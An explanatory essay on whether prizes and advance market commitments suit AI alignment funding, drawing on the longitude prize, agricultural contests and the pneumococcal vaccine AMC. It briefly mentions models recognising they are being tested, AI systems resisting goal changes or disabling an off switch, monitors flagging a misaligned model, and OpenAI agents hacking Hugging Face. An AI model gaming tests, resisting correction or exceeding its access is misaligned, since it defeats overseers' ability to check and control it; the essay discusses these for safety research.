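# Prizes and credit for AI alignment research: rewarding results without rewarding recklessness

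## What alignment funders pay for, and what recklessness would mean

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and remain correctable by people. Governments, AI companies and philanthropists pay for it, mostly through grants and salaries. In 2026 several writers proposed that funders should also reward finished results, with prizes or binding promises to buy them. Such rewards have long been used outside AI. In 1714, for example, the British government offered one for a method of measuring longitude at sea. Whether they would work for alignment depends on what counts as an alignment result and what people might do to win the money.

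### A tool and a theorem

Petri is a free tool for automated alignment testing, released in October 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An "auditor" model simulates a scenario for the model under test, e.g. one in which it could deceive a user or help with a harmful request. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

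The theoretical example is Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025). An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction from people, including changes to its goal. Most goals give a system some reason to resist, because a system with a new goal will usually do worse by the old one. Hudson's method turns such a goal into one without that reason. Each action comes in two versions: a₀ rejects updates to the goal and a₁ accepts them. The new goal scores both versions by Q(a₀), the long-run value that the old goal gives to the rejecting version, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

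reward for a₀ = Q(a₀); reward for a₁ = Q(a₀) + δ

Suppose an action is worth 10 under the old goal if nobody changes the goal afterwards, and 4 if somebody does. A system with the old goal rejects the change. Under the new goal, rejecting scores 10 and accepting scores 10 + δ, so the system accepts. Disabling an off switch first would lose 2 in work, scoring only 8, and would gain nothing because the system could already reject the change without losing anything. The new goal also leaves out all later rewards, because Q already includes the action's long-run worth.

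### Push and pull funding

Push funding, such as a grant or a salary, is paid before the work is done, while pull funding is paid only once a result exists. *Innovation inducement prizes*, a research survey by the economist Heidi Williams, reviews the main forms of pull funding. An inducement prize offers a reward in advance for reaching a stated goal. A retroactive prize rewards finished work for which no goal was set beforehand. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to subsidise purchases of a product that does not yet exist or is not yet made at scale. In a patent buyout, a government or donor buys an inventor's patent, usually so that everyone can use the invention. *Can Pull Financing Support Both Climate and Development Goals?*, a Center for Global Development blog post, compares pull funding to marking a finish line and then starting a race, and push funding to investing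 in one horse.

Pull funding suits a funder who cannot tell who will succeed but can recognise success. Thomas Kalil argued in a 2006 Hamilton Project paper, *Prizes for Technological Innovation*, that a prize lets a government set a goal without deciding who is best placed to reach it or which technical approach is most promising. Sayed and Snyder model this in a preliminary draft, *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* (2026). Each team has a cost c of trying and a probability p of succeeding, and the funder can observe neither. The funder may pay R to every team that tries (push), x to every team that succeeds (pull), or both. A team joins if R + px ≥ c. With push alone, a team joins if c ≤ R, whatever its chance of success. With pull alone, it joins if c/p ≤ x, so teams with a low chance of success relative to their cost stay out.

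Suppose one team needs $0.9m and has a 50% chance of success, while another needs $0.8m and has a 5% chance. If a funder offers each team a $1m grant, both accept, and the funder spends $2m for a 52.5% chance of at least one success. If it offers a $2m prize instead, only the first team enters, and the funder expects to spend $1m for a 50% chance of success.

Sayed and Snyder prove that, except in boundary cases, the cheapest scheme includes some pull funding. Pure push funding beats pure pull when the funder insists on a high probability of success or when few teams exist, because even a huge prize won't attract the teams with the lowest odds. The first condition arguably holds for alignment, at least for a funder who thinks failure would be catastrophic. The second is less clear, since a recent British call for alignment proposals drew more than 800 applications. The model also assumes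 that the funder knows in advance which innovation to ask for, and it leaves out teams that can't afford to work unpaid until the prize arrives.

Williams finds widespread agreement that pull incentives, such as prizes, typically cannot support basic science, because nobody can define the desired output in advance. Grants cover costs as they arise, and they may leave researchers freer to share early findings, which prize contestants have a reason to hide.

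### The money in 2026

Nearly all the philanthropic money for AI safety is push funding. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest such funder, committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351m in 2025. It is on track to pass $1bn in 2026, with $352m in August alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its largest AI safety grant, $160m, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that does rigorous alignment research. The grant has a base of $108m, and the other $52m depends on hiring success and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Neither condition concerns findings, so even the conditional part is push funding. In Britain, the Alignment Project, which AISI runs with a coalition of governments, companies and charities, put £27m into 60 projects,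 according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That total includes £5.6m from OpenAI, whose *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the amount as $7.5m. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1m, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Prizes are much smaller. The Corrigibility Research Fund's two rounds together come to about one two-thousandth of the Resolution grant. Max Harms, who manages the fund, gave out $27,000 in July 2026 and announced another $48,000 in September, for about two dozen researchers in all, according to his *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026).

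### Why alignment is awkward to buy

Success is hard to verify because a model can often tell from oddities in a scenario that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that the researcher then no longer sees how the model behaves in general. A good score on Petri, a testing tool, may therefore mean that the model behaves well or only that it recognized the test. Petri's third version makes tests more realistic by running them with the instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in real use.

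Theoretical work has a different gap, because anyone with the training can check Hudson's algebra, but the algebra doesn't show whether a developer could train a real system to hold such a goal. Harms gave Hudson $14,000 and called the work perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, but saw no huge leap in any of the year's publications. The awards rested on one person's judgement, and Harms warned readers not to make much of the exact sums. A commenter on *Pulling on AI safety with money*, another 2026 essay in favour of pull funding, objected that many technical alignment problems lack robust metrics for grading a solution. The commenter added that where such metrics exist, AI systems may already be able to do the work. The essay's author suggested using formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system has some property, and relying on trusted judges with a looser rubric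 where that isn't possible.

Much of the value is also public. One person's use of an idea does not use it up, and it is often hard to stop others from copying it. Williams explains that competitive markets may therefore produce too few ideas. Petri is free to every developer, and Anthropic has since handed its development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that people across the industry will regard the results as neutral. If the tool prevents an accident, the people it protects will not be charged for it. This is the usual argument for charitable or public funding, whether push or pull. A reward that makes researchers hoard their findings therefore destroys part of what the funder is paying for.

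A third difficulty is capability spillover, the part of a safety result that also helps build more powerful AI. Safety and capability gains can be closely linked, as in one project funded by a UK AISI grant. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. More predictable training might be easier to steer towards safe outcomes. The project will also test whether a technical change can make training converge faster and improve performance, which anyone building a more powerful model would also want. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects* sets out the nonprofit's strict rule against pursuing, in its own work, research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities. Whether the Stanford project would meet that rule depends on whether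 the steering works without the gain in performance, which nobody can know before doing the research.

Finally, some results are information hazards, meaning true information whose spread creates risk. In December 2026, for example, the US government said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of cryptographic systems now in use (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #87*). Soon afterwards, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed flaws they had independently found in cryptography that the internet relies on. The details of such flaws help both the people repairing a system and the people attacking it. A precise account of how a model evades its monitors would also help both groups, so a funder who wants to reward that work must find a way to pay for it without making it public.

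### What recklessness would mean

A reward can give researchers a reason to take risks that fall on other people. The clearest example is publishing a result before running the tests that might disprove it. If only the first team to finish gets paid, a team that spends another month on checks may lose the whole reward. If it skips those checks, a developer may end up relying on a safeguard that does not work.

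Overclaiming means stating more than the evidence supports, and even a researcher who checks results carefully can do it. For example, a low rate of bad behaviour on Petri is evidence about how a model behaves in simulated scenarios. A researcher who cites that rate to announce that the model is safe has overclaimed, even if every number is right. Judges who cannot easily verify the larger claim may pay for it anyway.

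A researcher can avoid both faults and still do harm by disclosing a capability advance, a finding that makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build, whatever its effect on safety. The result may be true, well tested and modestly described, but the harm comes from what other developers do with it. A rule that pays for publication gives the author no reason to withhold it.

Dangerous experiments do their harm while they are being run, whether or not anyone publishes the results. A researcher might give a model more access to outside systems than a study needs, or spend too little time on containment, because a dramatic demonstration is more likely to win a prize. The hazard is real. Coefficient Giving mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days.

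Grants do not remove these temptations. A team that depends on renewals also has a reason to make its findings look strong, and Resolution plans to raise larger sums once it has shown success. But most prizes make the problem worse because they reward good outcomes without penalizing harmful ones.

### Delaney's case for prizes

In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Oscar Delaney makes a general case for moving some AI safety money from push funding, which pays for work in advance, to pull funding, which pays for results. Pull funders pay only for work that proved valuable, though Delaney concedes that the work might have happened without the prize. He thinks prizes work best when the winner is hard to predict, a valid solution is easy to verify, and publicity is welcome.

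He acknowledges that contestants will exploit badly written winning conditions, and that even well-written ones may draw people away from more important problems. Rival teams keep their work secret and repeat one another's intermediate steps, and people without savings may be unable to compete. He proposes smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners share those results, and a mix of up-front funding and payment for results.

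Delaney argues that more advanced AI might later help judge entries, sparing the experts who now assess grant applications. There are perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world, according to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026). Delaney also argues that a donor whose investments are growing very fast does better to pay a prize later than a grant now, and that the gain could easily exceed a factor of two. Many of the prospective donors hold stakes in AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the head of Coefficient Giving projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

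A reader of Delaney's essay replied that the gain from delaying a prize exists only if the funder expects higher returns than the researcher does. If the funder's money grows at a yearly rate g and the researcher discounts later payments at a yearly rate d, a dollar that the funder invests for T years is worth ((1 + g)/(1 + d))^T to the researcher today. If both rates are 100%, that value is one dollar, so a prize of £2m next year attracts no more effort than £1m now. If the funder's money doubles in a year and the researcher discounts at 10%, the value is $1.82, and Delaney is right that waiting makes the prize more attractive. But a researcher who has to borrow to cover rent may discount at a higher rate than any donor earns, in which case delay makes the prize less attractive.

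The reply seems correct, and it narrows the argument to a claim about who has access to the best investments. Coefficient Giving leans the other way on timing, holding that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years because hiring and planning take time. That objection is weaker against a prize whose contestants can finance themselves, since they can start before the funder pays.

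How much the size of the prize matters is also uncertain. In the comments on the forum copy of *AI safety prizes* (2026), a commenter called Austin argued that prize supporters overrate a big pot of money and underrate the work of finding entrants and giving them fast feedback. Another commenter replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

Delaney is more cautious about specific targets than he is in his general argument. He thinks prizes are most promising for hardware and methods that verify what AI chips are doing, because a funder can specify these in detail. He places AI control, which tries to keep even a misaligned model from doing damage, somewhere in the middle. A contest might reward a weak supervisor model that reliably flags the malicious actions of a strong, deliberately misaligned one, but somebody would first have to build the misaligned model and contain it. For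 alignment science itself, he doubts that anyone can specify a solution in enough detail. He considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", payable only if a diverse panel of researchers agrees with high certainty that it has been solved, but he expects progress to come in many increments, which a single final award would suit poorly.

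## Prizes announced in advance: how they work and what the record shows

Delaney's doubt about a prize for alignment science concerns the first step in running any inducement prize, which is to write down a goal before anyone has reached it. The British Parliament set a numerical goal in the Longitude Act of 1714. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, the Act offered a top reward of £20,000 for a method that could determine a ship's longitude to within half a degree after six weeks' sailing to the West Indies, and smaller rewards for less accurate methods.

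### From the goal to the payment

Parliament fixed the target and left the date open. A sponsor can instead fix a date and reward the best entry on the day, as DARPA, the US military's research agency, did in its 2005 contest for driverless vehicles. In a comment on *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a literature review that the research organisation Rethink Priorities produced for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one reader pointed out that a deadline allows a vaguer goal but may leave the sponsor without a satisfactory entry. A target with no deadline can motivate people for a long time, but it has to be very clear.

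Next the sponsor sets the size of the reward, usually without knowing what a solution will cost or be worth. In 1760 the Royal Society of Arts, a London body that paid for useful inventions, offered £10 for a supply of marbled paper. It raised the prize to £100 after potential applicants complained that £10 was negligible compared with the paper's commercial value (Khan 2017, *Prestige and Profit*).

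The sponsor must also decide whether to give the whole prize to one winner. In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons compared a single $15,000 prize with ten smaller ones in a software contest, and the single prize produced more novel work. But a single prize may suit a one-off contest better than a series. Hofstetter and colleagues, whose work the Rethink Priorities review summarises, found that people who won nothing in a first winner-takes-all contest put less effort into the next one.

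Entry and testing come next. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held contests for farm machinery at its annual shows from 1839. It charged non-members five shillings per entry and refunded the fee if the idea was new, even if the machine did not work. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) describes the trials that followed. Reapers cut corn on a working farm during the harvest. For the ploughs, the Society's engineer invented an instrument that measured the force needed to pull each one. In 1878 the trials cost an estimated £2,000 a year, whereas the cash prizes the Society paid averaged only about £150 a show over the century, at 1871 prices.

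Payment depended on the judges' verdict. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough, and the American inventor Cyrus McCormick won it the following year with an improved model. The sponsor paid nothing for failed entries, so the contestants bore those costs themselves. Even the winners recovered only part of their costs, since the average cash award was about a third of the price of one machine.

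### Why a crowd of entrants helps and wastes

Suppose a sponsor offers $2m to a single winner. Each team must spend $200,000 to compete and has a 20% chance of finding a solution, whatever the other teams do. If several succeed, each is equally likely to win the prize. With n teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and each team's expected winnings are $2m × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/n.

| Teams | Chance of at least one solution | Expected prize per team | Total spent by all teams |
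|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $400,000 | $0.2m |
| 4 | 59% | $295,000 | $0.8m |
| 8 | 83% | $208,000 | $1.6m |
| 12 | 93% | $155,000 | $2.4m |

If the teams care only about money and know how many rivals they have, eight will enter. A ninth would spend $200,000 to win an average of $192,000. The eighth team spends as much as the first but raises the chance of success by only about four percentage points, compared with twenty for the first, because another team has probably solved the problem. The eight teams produce an average of 1.6 solutions, though the sponsor needs only one.

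This duplication uses up researchers' time, which doesn't appear in the sponsor's accounts. A funder who cares about a whole field, rather than one result, should count that time as a drawback of the prize. The secrecy between rivals that Delaney warned about increases the time lost.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that each team's luck is independent. If all twelve try the same method, they may all fail together, so the last eleven add very little and variety matters more than numbers. Boudreau and colleagues analysed about 10,000 software contests and found that limiting the number of competitors made each one try harder but reduced the chance of an exceptionally good solution. On highly uncertain problems, contests with more competitors did better overall. In a separate analysis of 166 scientific challenges, Jeppesen and Lakhani found that people from outside a problem's field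 were more likely to solve it. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* draws on both studies to recommend a large, diverse group of competitors for uncertain problems.

### A century of ploughs and reapers

The Agricultural Society's records cover 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939, so they provide better evidence than the individual stories on which much of the argument over prizes rests. Brunt and colleagues sorted these entries and awards into twelve categories of technology and matched them with British patents. Because the Society announced its prizes a year ahead, the researchers could test whether a category drew more entries and more patents when its turn for prizes came.

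The Society may have offered prizes where invention was already increasing, in which case patents would have risen anyway. A rule change helps separate the effect of the prizes from such trends. From 1856 to 1872, the prizes followed a three-year rotation that the Society had set in 1855: first implements for tillage and drainage, then machines for cultivating and harvesting, then machines for preparing crops for market and food for cattle. Inventors' ideas are unlikely to have followed the same cycle by chance. If patents for harvesting machines rose whenever harvesting prizes were offered, the prizes are a likely cause.

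Prizes clearly raised entry. Over the whole century, doubling the prize money in a category went with 7% more entrants, and each extra medal went with 12% more. In the rotation years, a gold medal went with 144% more entrants, although in one version of the analysis this effect disappeared once the economists accounted for the cash offered alongside it. Doubling the number of cash awards raised entry by 23%, while making each award larger did not raise it.

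The effect on patents is much less certain. Over the full century, Brunt and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. In the rotation years, which they trust most, an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in the category, and doubling the cash with less than 1% more. When they counted only patents that were renewed for a £50 fee, an extra medal was associated with an 18% increase. That figure, too, loses statistical significance once they control for cash prizes. The rotation results rest on only 159 observations from ten categories.

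An earlier draft of the same study, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2008), reported larger effects, with each medal raising renewed patents by 33%, and by 20 to 21% in the rotation years. By 2011 the first result was no longer statistically significant. The effect is probably positive, but its size is too uncertain for a funder to plan around.

The prizes seem to have encouraged new inventions, not only drawn inventors away from other machines. In the rotation years, 454 people entered at least twice, and 95 of them changed category. These repeat entrants were no more likely to change when a new category offered prizes. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the contests, perhaps because they learned from the prize list what farmers needed.

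Two versions of the published article's abstract differ on this point. The one quoted in *Economics of Innovation* (2012), a blog post, rules out redirected effort as an explanation, as the 2011 working paper did. The other, listed for Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), *Inducement prizes and innovation*, includes it as part of the explanation. The second wording fits the evidence better, because the test for switching covers only people who appear in the records more than once. The economists also concede that some inventors may have held back a finished machine until its category's turn came, which would make a delay look like a burst of invention.

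### What a medal is worth

The publicity was worth more than the cash, because a winner could advertise the Society's approval to farmers and a typical show drew about 100,000 visitors. In 1848 the implement makers agreed unanimously that even a winning prize did not cover their expenses and lost time. In 1855 a group of established firms objected that the prizes were "an undue stimulus to competition", which suggests that the contests were working.

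Later evidence on prestige is mixed but leans the same way. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* covers six studies of the question. Four found medals and reputation were the stronger incentive, and two found that money added something that recognition alone did not. The consultancy McKinsey found only a weak correlation between a prize's cash value and how often people mentioned it online. But prestige also costs money. Jim English, whom McKinsey interviewed, estimated that some $50,000 prizes cost $500,000 or more a year to run, including publicity and administration.

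A study of retroactive prizes suggests that public recognition can also affect a whole field. Jin, Ma and Uzzi compared the topics of winners of 405 scientific prizes with similar topics that had won nothing. In the five to ten years after an award, the winning topics had 40% more publications and 37% more newcomers. These figures measure attention, which may come at other researchers' expense. Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart found that researchers working close to a prizewinner's subject were cited less afterwards, except in neglected fields, where the extra attention to the winner offset the loss. A respected medal for alignment research could therefore draw researchers to a good topic, or draw too many to a fashionable one.

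### The inventors who stayed away

The Royal Society of Arts, which Khan studied, fared much worse. It gave thousands of prizes from 1754 onwards, but would not reward patented inventions and made winners give up any claim to a patent. An inventor with something valuable therefore had to choose between a prize and a patent. John Morris, a Greenwich carpenter, turned down twenty guineas for his improved window shutters and patented them instead. Adam Scott accepted thirty guineas for a plough and agreed to sell it for two and a half guineas. He then sold it for about four times as much, under a patent in another person's name, and the Society barred him from future awards.

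Khan compared a random sample of about 2,500 awards with patent records. Only 14.8% were for things that could have been patented. The medals also tended to go to fields that had accumulated relatively few patents by 1890, so they were a poor predictor of where technology was heading. Khan attributes this to adverse selection, in which people with marketable inventions patented them and the prize committees mostly saw what was left. The Society eventually came to a similar view, dropped its hostility to patents, and began lobbying for a better patent system.

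The Society had problems besides the patent rule. In 1795 its committees offered prizes for spinning wheels, decades after spinning was mechanised. Between 1754 and 1782 more than half of the money went to the "polite arts", such as painting and drawing, which interested its wealthy members. In 1760 it offered a prize for making Turkey red, a valued dye, and paid for a method that turned out not to work. It offered the prize again and paid another claimant in 1764, but still did not get a usable dye. Khan's data cannot fully separate the damage done by the patent rule from that done by poor choices and weak tests. Nor do they show what the prizewinners would have invented without prizes.

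The rotation in the agricultural study, by contrast, gives a plausible comparison between years with prizes and years without. But as Khan points out, inventors could hold a patent and win a medal for the same machine. The results are therefore evidence about adding prizes to a patent system, but little evidence about replacing patents with prizes.

Together, the two studies suggest that a prize works better as a supplement to other rewards than as a substitute for them. In alignment, the alternative to a prize is more likely to be a start-up or a job at an AI company than a patent. A theorem like Hudson's has no obvious buyer, so its author gives up little by publishing it openly to qualify for a prize. A training method that makes models both safer and more capable has many buyers, and its inventor may well ignore the prize. That could be an advantage for a funder worried about capability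 spillover, who may not want to pay for such methods, but the funder shouldn't expect the prize to attract the field's most commercially useful work.

### What Harrison was paid

The longitude prize is now usually told as the story of an ingenious outsider cheated by a committee. John Harrison, a clockmaker, tried to build a timekeeper that stayed accurate on a moving ship. A navigator can find a ship's longitude by comparing local time, which the sun gives, with the time at a place of known longitude. The earth turns half a degree in two minutes, so to find longitude within half a degree after six weeks at sea, the timekeeper could be off by no more than two minutes.

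For most of his career Harrison lived on something close to grants. According to MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem*, Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal, advised him in 1730 to look for money elsewhere before approaching the Board of Longitude, which administered the reward. From 1737 the Board advanced him money to improve his clocks. Royal Museums Greenwich describes 25 years of good relations between Harrison and the Board, and quotes a letter in which his son William conceded that until about 1761 they had met no difficulties "besides those which nature threw in our way".

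The dispute began after Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch now known as H4, beat the required accuracy on a voyage to the West Indies. Harrison believed he had won the full reward. But the Act also required a method that was "practicable and useful at sea", according to Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*, and one excellent watch would not help the navy much if nobody else could make another. The Board therefore proposed to pay £7,500 once Harrison had explained how the watch worked and handed over his timekeepers, and a further £10,000 once other timekeepers had proved accurate to half a degree in a trial. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison* sets out these terms. Parliament put new conditions into law in May 1765.

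Harrison explained the watch and received the £7,500. He then made one of the two further copies the Board wanted, and eventually appealed to King George III. In 1773 Parliament granted him £8,750. Over 36 years he received £23,065, which is more than the top reward of £20,000, but that total includes advances and expenses. The Board never awarded the top reward to anyone as a lump sum.

Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Birth of the Board of Longitude*, find that the dispute was about whether the tests were adequate, what Harrison had to disclose and whether others could copy his work, and that it also involved accusations of self-interest. *Law and Longitude*, a legal analysis, concludes that the popular account is unfair to the Board, which had read the statute reasonably. The Board's standard seems right, because a single success may be luck and a secret method is of little public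 use. But Harrison had worked for decades before anyone spelled out what "practicable and useful" would require, so he had reason to feel that the requirements had changed. The Board would have avoided much trouble by writing disclosure and replication into the terms at the start.

It is harder to say whether the prize brought about the marine chronometer. An early draft by Nicholas, *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude* (2015), found that the timing of the Board's progress payments had no systematic effect on entry or patents. The published version, Burton and Nicholas's *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (2017), is more favourable. It concludes that the prize attracted key inventors, the progress payments helped them invest in research, and patents, which the Act allowed, led them to disclose their designs. Khan's *Inventing Prizes* (2015) lists the longitude prize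 among the potentially misleading case studies in this literature. It is poor evidence of what prizes can do alone, since advances paid for much of the work and an appeal to the King secured the last large payment.

### Rockets and driverless vehicles

Modern contests have attracted a lot of outside money. The Ansari X Prize paid $10m in 2004 for suborbital spaceflight, and the 26 competing teams spent more than $100m in total, according to Brunt and colleagues. If every team had had an equal chance of winning, each could have expected about $385,000 in return for an average outlay of nearly $4m, so the purse alone cannot explain why they entered. They may have wanted publicity, had wealthy backers with an interest in spaceflight, or hoped to sell flights later.

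Supporters call this leverage, and *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* collects estimates of between two and fifty dollars of private spending per dollar of prize money, with the highest for the DARPA contest. The figures are rough. One estimate puts the X Prize teams' spending at forty times the purse, while the usual estimate is ten times. Rethink Priorities did not check the figures, and warns that researchers may have neglected contests that attracted little interest. Its own best guess for a large prize is between two and ten dollars of private spending per dollar of prize money.

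A high ratio is also ambiguous, because the 26 teams could have spent the extra $90m trying different designs or mostly repeating one another's work. And the ratio doesn't show how much of the money would have gone into rockets without the prize.

Sigurdson (2021), whose dissertation the same review summarises, tracked the careers of more than 1,600 scientists, matching those who entered the 2005 DARPA contest with similar researchers who did not. Over the next ten years, participants worked with 31% more distinct co-authors a year, and more often with people from other disciplines. A contest can apparently build a research community, which a young field might value as much as the winning entry. But more co-authorship doesn't show that there was more invention, and Sigurdson found no rigorous quantitative study of what modern large prizes had done for innovation beyond the winning solution.

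### Which conditions alignment meets

Economic theory doesn't establish when a prize works better than a grant or a patent, according to Burstein and Murray (2016), cited in the Rethink Priorities review. The policy literature offers two rules of thumb. Prizes suit problems where the goal is clear but the route to it is not, and fields where inventors lack a paying market. Alignment fits the second rule fairly well, because much of its benefit goes to people who will never pay for it. It fits the first only partly, because the route is unknown but the goal is clear only for some pieces of the problem, such as proving a stated theorem or building a device that checks what an AI chip is doing.

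The historical cases also show that contestants need a way to cover their costs. The implement makers had machines to sell, the rocket teams had backers, and Harrison had advances. An alignment theorist may need little more than time and a salary, and could plausibly compete for a modest prize. Someone testing a safeguard on a large model also needs computing power, and is much less likely to compete unless a funder or an AI company provides it beforehand. For this kind of work, a prize without upfront support would favour people who already work at AI companies.

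Alignment differs most from farm machinery in testing. The Agricultural Society tried its reapers in a field at harvest time, under nearly the same conditions that farmers would face. If the judges made a mistake, buyers would find out within a season. A safeguard for an AI system may pass every test judges can devise and still fail in use, especially if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Replication, which the Board of Longitude demanded of Harrison, would help catch a method that works only on one model or only in its inventor's hands, but it would not catch a flaw that all the tests share.

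This limits how far a funder can copy the medals, the cheapest part of the agricultural contests. Alignment researchers probably value recognition, and a good medal might motivate them for far less money than a large cash prize. But the farm medals were valuable because buyers used them to judge which machines worked. Developers would use an alignment medal to decide which safeguards to trust, and if the test behind it is weak, the publicity will help spread a safeguard that doesn't work.

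## Advance market commitments: paying for use

An advance market commitment (AMC) pays a subsidy each time a customer buys the product, whereas an inducement prize pays when judges approve an entry. Under an AMC, the developer of a product that passes technical tests but attracts no buyers earns nothing. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mostly affect countries too poor to offer drug companies a profitable market.

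### The hold-up problem

A vaccine maker has to pay for research, trials and a factory before it sells a single dose. It cannot get that money back, so it then does better to sell at any price above the cost of making each dose than to sell nothing. Buyers know this and can force the price down until it covers little more than production. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A firm that expects this builds a small factory or none, and buyers go without doses they would gladly have paid for.

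*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) calculates how much capacity is lost this way. In its model, a donor buys vaccine for a poor country from a single firm. Each dose costs c to make, and the capacity to make one dose a year costs κ a year to finance. The firm builds its factory, then bargains with the donor and gets a share β of the gains from the deal. A donor that owned the factory would enlarge it until one more dose was worth only c + κ. An independent firm stops earlier, when one more dose is still worth c + κ/β, because it pays for all the capacity but receives only part of the return.

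Suppose c and κ are both $1 and the firm keeps a quarter of the gains. The firm will not add capacity for a dose worth less than $5 to the donor, even though supplying that dose costs only $2. If the first dose is worth $8 and the value falls by $1 with every 25m doses, the firm builds capacity for 75m doses a year, although capacity for 150m would be worth building.

An AMC fixes part of the payment before the firm invests. Donors lock money into a fund and promise to subsidize each dose that eligible countries buy. In return, the firm promises to keep its price near the cost of production after the fund runs out, which protects buyers from monopoly pricing. Kremer and colleagues note that the basic version of the scheme would give the firm no reason to invest if donors could still spend the money on something else.

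Even a locked fund can fail to increase capacity. Suppose one firm draws a fixed subsidy per dose until the fund is empty. If it builds half the capacity, it draws the money half as fast, but the remaining balance earns interest, so the total is worth just as much to the firm. The subsidy therefore raises the firm's profits without giving it a reason to build a bigger factory. Intense competition would help, but vaccines often have only one or two suppliers.

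The remedy is to let each firm claim a share of the fund in proportion to the supply it commits to. In the example, an offer worth $1.80 a year for each dose of annual capacity would raise capacity from 75m to 120m. The donor would not want to offer more, because a higher subsidy would apply to every dose and cost more than the extra doses were worth to it.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 the Gates Foundation and five countries (Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway and Russia) pledged $1.5bn to a pilot AMC for vaccines against pneumococcus. The World Health Organization estimated that this bacterium was killing more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) review the results in *Advance Market Commitments*. All three economists helped design the pilot, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they are open about the gaps in the evidence.

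The vaccine alliance GAVI launched the scheme in 2009 for 73 low-income countries. Firms competed for ten-year contracts with a price cap of $3.50 a dose. GAVI projected a need for 200m doses a year, so a firm that promised X million doses a year secured X/200 of the fund. It then collected that share as a subsidy on its early sales. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30m doses a year, which secured each of them 15% of the fund, or $225m. A firm that delivered 30m doses a year for ten years would receive an average subsidy of 75 cents a dose on top of the $3.50, so most of its income would come from sales at the capped price.

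By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 countries, and annual deliveries exceeded 160 million doses, enough for more than 50 million children. By 2018 nearly half the children in GAVI countries were getting the full course, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. India, by far the largest of these countries, held the rate down by waiting until 2017 to adopt the vaccine and then limiting it to five states.

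Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. At the programme's initial prices, preventing the loss of one year of healthy life cost $83, which is very cheap by global health standards. These figures measure the benefits of the vaccine, but the economists acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual for working out how much of that benefit the AMC caused. Without the AMC, firms might still have made the vaccines, perhaps later or at other prices, and donors might have spent more on grants.

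The best available substitute is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which GAVI bought over a similar period without an AMC. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in GAVI countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did, and shortages were less severe. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread only as fast as the rotavirus one, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. A comparison of two vaccines cannot rule out other explanations, such as a difference in how urgently health ministries wanted each. But choosing rotavirus does not seem to have exaggerated the AMC's effect, since the other vaccines considered for comparison reached even lower coverage.

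The pilot is much weaker evidence that AMCs lead to new inventions. A pneumococcal vaccine already existed for the strains common in rich countries, and vaccines for the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials. The only vaccine to arrive later came from the Serum Institute of India. It qualified in 2019 and had also received substantial push funding. So the pilot probably got factories built sooner, but it hardly tested the original proposal, which was to spur the development of a vaccine that didn't yet exist.

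Covid-19 provided a larger test, but its results are harder to interpret. Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $2bn for 100m doses if regulators authorised the vaccine, and its orders from all manufacturers reached $29.2bn. The vaccines arrived very quickly, but the purchase contracts were only part of the reason. Governments everywhere were desperate for vaccines, and decades of publicly funded research had already produced key components.

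### Co-payments and lobbying

Countries in the pneumococcal scheme paid a small part of the price themselves. For a product still far from the market, such a co-payment tests whether the product is useful, because a contract written ten years ahead cannot list everything that matters about a vaccine. If a firm's vaccine meets the specification but clinics find it too awkward to use, countries will decline to pay their share, and the donors' money stays in the fund. Kremer and colleagues therefore call the co-payment a "kill switch".

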